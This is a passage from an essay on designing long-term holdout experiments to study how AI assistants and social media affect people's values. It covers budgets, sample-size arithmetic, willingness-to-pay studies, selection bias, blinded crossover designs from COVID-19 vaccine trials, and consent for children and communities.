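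The criticism limits what researchers can conclude from the results about Facebook at other times, but it doesn't invalidate the experiment, because random assignment still makes the comparison fair for the feeds people had in those months. The null results for attitudes may also be weaker evidence about the ordinary feed, since emergency measures that made the algorithmic feed milder could have hidden an effect it normally has.

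The same thing could happen in a long study of Alice's assistant. The company might add better photographs to the holdout's plain menu, or a supplier might start using AI to write the descriptions. As search engines begin to answer questions with AI, even people without the assistant encounter it. The holdout could gradually change from a group without AI to a group with a different kind of AI, even if nobody broke the rules.

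Freezing the plain menu would prevent some of this, but it would soon list dishes that restaurants no longer sell. The company could instead keep a dated log of every change to both versions and survey the two groups often enough to compare results before and after each change. If the gap between the groups halved in the week the new photographs appeared, analysts would know to check whether the photographs were the cause before concluding that people's values had changed.

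Outside researchers would need that log too, because participants can say what they think of a feed but can't report ranking changes that nobody told them about. Michael Wagner, the academic who evaluated the collaboration with Meta, judged its studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

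## What it costs to keep people unexposed

Interviews and careful logs add to the cost of a holdout, but the biggest expense is likely to be persuading people to go without something they want. A company can avoid most of this expense by withholding Alice's assistant from some customers at launch, because once people have it, somebody has to pay them to give it up. Zhao and colleagues paid participants $40 a week in their two-week AI deactivation study, which gives a rough budget for a longer experiment.

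Suppose researchers want to know how a year without AI assistants affects people's values. They want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. The earlier rule of thumb rounds slightly, and the more exact number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570.

Only one group has to give up AI for the year, so the payments come to

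1,570 × $40 × 52 = $3,265,600,

or about $3.3 million. This is a constructed budget, not the cost of a real study, and it leaves out staff, attrition and contamination. Zhao and colleagues lost a fifth of their participants in two weeks. To finish with 1,570 people after losing a fifth, researchers would have to start with about 1,960. If a quarter of the group secretly used AI, they would need about 1.8 times as many people, and the payments would rise to $5.8 million.

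The cost depends heavily on how small a difference the researchers want to detect:

| Smallest difference to detect | People in each group | Payments for one year without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 standard deviations | 175 | $0.36 million |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 | $3.3 million |
| 0.05 standard deviations | 6,280 | $13.1 million |

Researchers can reduce these figures by asking everyone the same questions at the start. If the correlation between first and last answers is r, adjusting for the first answers multiplies the required number of people by 1 − r². Assuming r is 0.7, this roughly halves the payments. Researchers can also recruit more AI users than abstainers, since each user costs little more than a survey. With four users for every abstainer, about 980 abstainers give the same precision as 1,570 in equal groups. Using both methods, researchers would need about 500 abstainers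 and $1 million.

### The price of a year

Forty dollars a week may not be enough to keep people from using AI for a year. People can put off some tasks for two weeks, but over a year they would have to do them without AI, perhaps alongside colleagues who use it. But people may also get used to going without. The Facebook users who left the site for four weeks before the 2018 election valued it less afterwards.

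In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment, drawn at random for each person from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They estimated that the average user would need $124.50 and the median user $11.40. Even at $500, 12% refused. They warn that a year without AI may cost more than twelve times as much as a month. Respondents may also have overlooked the AI built into search engines and customer service, which a strict holdout would have to avoid.

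By these figures, $40 a week, or about $173 a month, is about 15 times what the median user would need. But only 2,895 of the 7,900 people screened by Zhao and colleagues said they would accept it. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues were looking for people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and regular users value AI more. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, regular users' median price was $36.90 a month higher than that of infrequent users. That survey was also hypothetical, and people may ask for more when they might really have to stop.

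Prices change over time too. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that the average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 by March 2026, then fell slightly by July. A price fixed in January might no longer keep people in the study by autumn. Offering everyone $500 a month from the start would cost $9.4 million a year for a group of 1,570, and some people would still refuse.

To find out how much people would need to be paid to go a full year without AI, researchers could use a method that Bursztyn and colleagues used for social media. Each person states the lowest payment they would accept to leave a platform, and a computer then draws an offer at random. If the offer is high enough, the person may be selected to leave in return for the full offer. Asking for more than their true minimum can't raise the payment but can lose it, so people do best by answering honestly. Researchers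 could ask hundreds of people about a year without AI and then require only a few of them to complete it.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students who used TikTok or Instagram to name three such prices, each for a four-week period. A negative price means students would pay for it to happen.

| Who leaves | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | $55 | $47 |
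| The student, after researchers have offered to pay all other participating students at the university to leave | $39 | $37 |
| All participating students at the university, including this one | −$24 | −$6 |

The average TikTok user would therefore need to be paid $55 to quit alone but would pay $24 for everyone to quit. If a world without TikTok is worth $0 to her, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24, and being without it while others use it is worth −$24 − $55 = −$79. By this estimate, a student whom researchers pay to quit alone is much worse off, before the payment, than if TikTok didn't exist, and the payment mostly compensates her for being left out.

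Students who don't use the platforms may also want others to stop. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that the average payment to remove TikTok from campus rose from $24 to $43 when these students were included.

These figures are less certain than the price of leaving on one's own, because the researchers said they would carry out a university-wide deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of the students. Participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance of this at about 45%. But students who thought it more likely gave even more negative valuations, so doubt about the offer probably did not cause the result.

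The same method gave a different result for navigation apps, which students still valued highly even if everyone would lose them. AI assistants could resemble either case. Someone who uses one to plan dinner may find it nearly as useful when others stop using theirs, while a student whose classmates all use AI for their essays might be glad if everyone stopped. Without measurements for AI, we can't assume that a collective holdout would be cheaper per person.

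Keeping whole groups unexposed would be closer to the right comparison than keeping individuals unexposed. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) distinguishes a local intervention, in which one person quits while her peers carry on, from a global one, in which a whole population takes up a technology. An experiment on individuals can help someone decide whether to quit, but Felton recommends randomising whole groups to study mass adoption, and suggests the same for widespread access to generative AI.

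Paying whole communities is seldom realistic, though. If answers within a town have a correlation of 0.02, as assumed earlier, and researchers survey 500 people in each town, they need about 35 towns to match the precision of 1,570 independent answers. If each town has 10,000 residents and every resident receives $40 a week, the payments total $728 million a year. The researchers need answers from only 17,500 people, but they have to keep the assistant away from all 350,000 residents. A staggered launch avoids these payments because people in the later towns don't yet have the assistant to give up.

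Schools are a more manageable size. A British trial registered in July 2026 will randomise 30 to 36 whole year groups in 10 to 12 schools, with a target of 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15. For six weeks, an app will limit half the year groups to an hour of social media a day and block it overnight, according to the trial's public register entry, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026). Born in Bradford's *The IRL trial* puts the grant at £1.2 million, or about £267 per planned pupil. Limiting whole year groups will reduce the problem of being left out but won't remove it, because every school will have year groups in both conditions and pupils will still have friends and siblings without the limit.

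### Who agrees to stay away

A holdout of people who never use AI may not represent everyone else. Many people willing to give up AI for a year are likely to dislike it, hardly use it or have unusually strong views about doing things themselves. If the company recruited such people to learn how much its customers value home cooking, it might get too many keen cooks and overestimate that value.

The Instagram experiment shows how large this difference can be. Only 46% of users were willing to take part in a deactivation study, and 57% of them said they would prefer a world without Instagram. Among those who refused, the figure was 39%. The share among all users was therefore about

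0.46 × 57% + 0.54 × 39% = 47%.

A study of volunteers alone would have overestimated the percentage by 10 points. With 1,570 people, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, so the bias would be four times as large. Recruiting more volunteers would reduce the margin of error but not the bias.

This bias matters more when a value-learning system treats the holdout's answers as what the public would want than when researchers only want to estimate the technology's effect and that effect is similar for volunteers and others.

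The problem grows with time. In the AI study, about 14% of the people assigned to two weeks without AI didn't complete the final survey. If a group lost people at that rate every two weeks, only 2% would remain after a year. The rate would almost certainly slow, because those who found abstention hardest would leave first, but their departure would make the remaining group less typical.

Researchers could measure some of this selection by offering people different payments at random, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did, and asking about their values before they decide. If people who accept $20 a week care much more about self-reliance than those who accept only at $100, a holdout recruited at $20 will overrepresent that value. Researchers should also keep surveying people who leave the holdout, since this costs far less than keeping them off AI.

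A random delay at launch largely avoids self-selection, because the company doesn't need volunteers.

### Giving up the control group in vaccine trials

Researchers sometimes have to end a holdout because the thing they are withholding works. In 2020, COVID-19 vaccine trials gave some participants a vaccine and others a placebo. The mRNA vaccine trials had enough cases for an analysis within four months, and early results from at least three trials far exceeded the 50% efficacy threshold set by American regulators. Follmann, Fintzi and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Durability of Vaccine Effect Following Blinded Crossover*, argued that researchers would at some point have to offer placebo recipients the vaccine. These people were at risk from a disease the vaccine could prevent, and they might soon be able to get the vaccine elsewhere. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes a broad consensus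 in favour of the offer.

Once placebo recipients were offered the vaccine and took it, researchers could no longer directly compare vaccinated people with a randomly assigned unvaccinated group. This made it harder to tell how long protection lasted and whether any harm appeared later.

Follmann and colleagues proposed a blinded crossover to keep some of this evidence. Placebo recipients would receive the vaccine, vaccine recipients would receive a placebo, and neither group would know the order. Researchers would then compare people vaccinated early with those vaccinated late. If the early group began to catch the disease more often, protection must be fading.

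The method can also estimate what would have happened without any vaccine. In one of their examples, equal groups have 25 cases with the vaccine and 125 with the placebo, so efficacy is 1 − 25/125 = 80%. After the crossover, the early group has 41 cases and the newly vaccinated group has 39. If the vaccine again prevents 80% of cases in people who have just received it, an unvaccinated group would have had 39 × 5 = 195 cases. The early group's efficacy is then

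1 − 41/195 = 79%,

so it has hardly changed. If the early group instead had 53 cases and the new group 9, the inferred unvaccinated group would have 45, and efficacy would be −18%, a sign of possible harm.

This reconstruction is less reliable than a real control group because it assumes that new recipients benefit as much in the second period as earlier recipients did in the first. Follmann and colleagues calculated that it would also be much worse at detecting late harm in a subgroup with few cases. The crossover design had poor power to detect a doubling of the disease rate, although it often detected a quadrupling. A longer first period improves later estimates, which is an argument for keeping the original control group as long as is ethical.

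Blinding mattered because people who learn they have been vaccinated may stop wearing masks, while those still waiting may not. But of the trials supported by the American COVID-19 Prevention Network, only PREVENT-19 used a blinded crossover, according to *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure*. In the COVE and ENSEMBLE trials, researchers told participants what they had received. Researchers can also vaccinate the control group in stages, which keeps part of it available for comparison for longer. *Vaccine trials during a pandemic* traces this approach to a hepatitis B vaccine programme in The Gambia and notes that its cost and logistics may discourage researchers from using it.

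A company could adapt the crossover when it releases a holdout. In the home-cooking example, the assistant lowered ratings by 3 points in its first year. Suppose the company then gives the assistant to the holdout, and a year later the original users average 2 and the former holdout averages 2.5. If the assistant also lowered the former holdout's ratings by 3 points, that group would have averaged 2.5 + 3 = 5.5 without it, and the effect of two years' use would be 2 − 5.5 = −3.5 points.

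The assumption behind this estimate is more doubtful for AI than for a vaccine, because the company may have changed the assistant and people may have heard more about it. People would also notice if they were given a placebo assistant. The company should therefore survey the holdout just before giving its members access, since that is the last chance to record their answers before they use the assistant.

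### Who bears the cost

Everyone benefits from the evidence, but the holdout's members bear most of the burden. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that there are 115 million American adult users, so the $3.3 million budget is about three cents per user. Even modest improvements in an assistant could be worth that. This is a reason to pay the holdout's members properly, but it doesn't entitle anyone to keep them in the holdout.

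Continuing to withhold the vaccines exposed people to a known danger. The harm of withholding AI assistants is less clear. People who gave them up for two weeks became slightly less lonely, and at launch nobody may know which group will be better off. That could change during a long study. If an assistant became much better than other sources of medical advice, for example, the holdout's members should get access to it even if the study had years left to run. The organisers should decide in advance what evidence would end the holdout, and put this in the consent form. Follmann and colleagues recommend including a crossover in the original consent, because otherwise researchers have to ask everyone for consent again.

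People also need to be able to leave without a large penalty. Bursztyn and colleagues told students that they could return to their accounts whenever they wanted but would lose the payment. That is reasonable for four weeks. But if a year's $2,080 depends on finishing, someone who needs an assistant in week 50 would lose all of it. Weekly payments would reduce that loss, and might also improve the evidence because people would have less reason to hide occasional use.

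Consent is harder to obtain from a community. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that 60% of active TikTok users in their sample would be better off if nobody at their university used it. Even if most people voted for a collective holdout, the rest would not have consented to it. A delayed launch is easier to defend because companies often release products in some places before others. However, people who have to wait still miss whatever benefit the product offers during the delay.

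Children are an especially difficult case. Evidence about them may matter most, as the reading results from Notel suggest, but they can't consent as adults do, and the research may mainly benefit others. DSIT's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026), a British government study, interviewed 309 people aged 13 to 17 and their parents before a month in which some of the young people restricted or gave up social media. Several described feeling isolated, particularly because their friends had no such limits. Some couldn't keep to their assigned restriction and followed a different one. The young people were more willing to accept limits that applied to everyone. The study was qualitative and did not assign people at random, so it can't show how common these reactions would be.

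The register entry for the school trial lists exclusion, and bullying as a result, among its risks. If a holdout lasts years, researchers should get permission from the children as well as their parents, and ask the children again as they grow older. DSIT's participants similarly thought restrictions should allow more autonomy with age.

Government policy can also disrupt a trial's comparison between groups. In June 2026, while DSIT's researchers were still conducting interviews, the prime minister announced a social media ban for under-16s. If such a ban takes effect during a trial, the control group loses access too. It could create a large group with little exposure, but without a randomly assigned comparison group of the same age.

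### What each safeguard costs

The table compares illustrative costs for the three safeguards, with deactivation listed separately. The survey cost is based on the $22.25 Zhao and colleagues paid each person who completed all their surveys. The $10 of lost monthly revenue and the $1,500 per person for a deliberative weekend are assumptions.

| Method | Illustrative direct cost | Can it start after exposure is widespread? |
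|---|---|---|
| Preference record from 1,570 people | $35,000 | Only as a baseline for later technologies |
| Holdout of 1,570 people from launch, for a year | $190,000 in lost revenue | Only for new versions or features |
| Year-long deactivation of 1,570 people | $3.3 million | Yes, but it measures the effect of stopping |
| Deliberation among 500 people for a weekend | $750,000 | Yes, though exposure may have shaped their judgements |

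These figures leave out staff, long-term storage and the control groups. They also buy different things, so the cheapest isn't necessarily the best value.

The order of spending is clearer. The preference record has to come first, and a company can afford one even if it doubts that anyone will ever need it. The company also has to decide on a holdout before launch, because withholding the assistant then costs a small fraction of what it would cost to pay people to give it up later. Deliberation can wait until there is a particular question to discuss.
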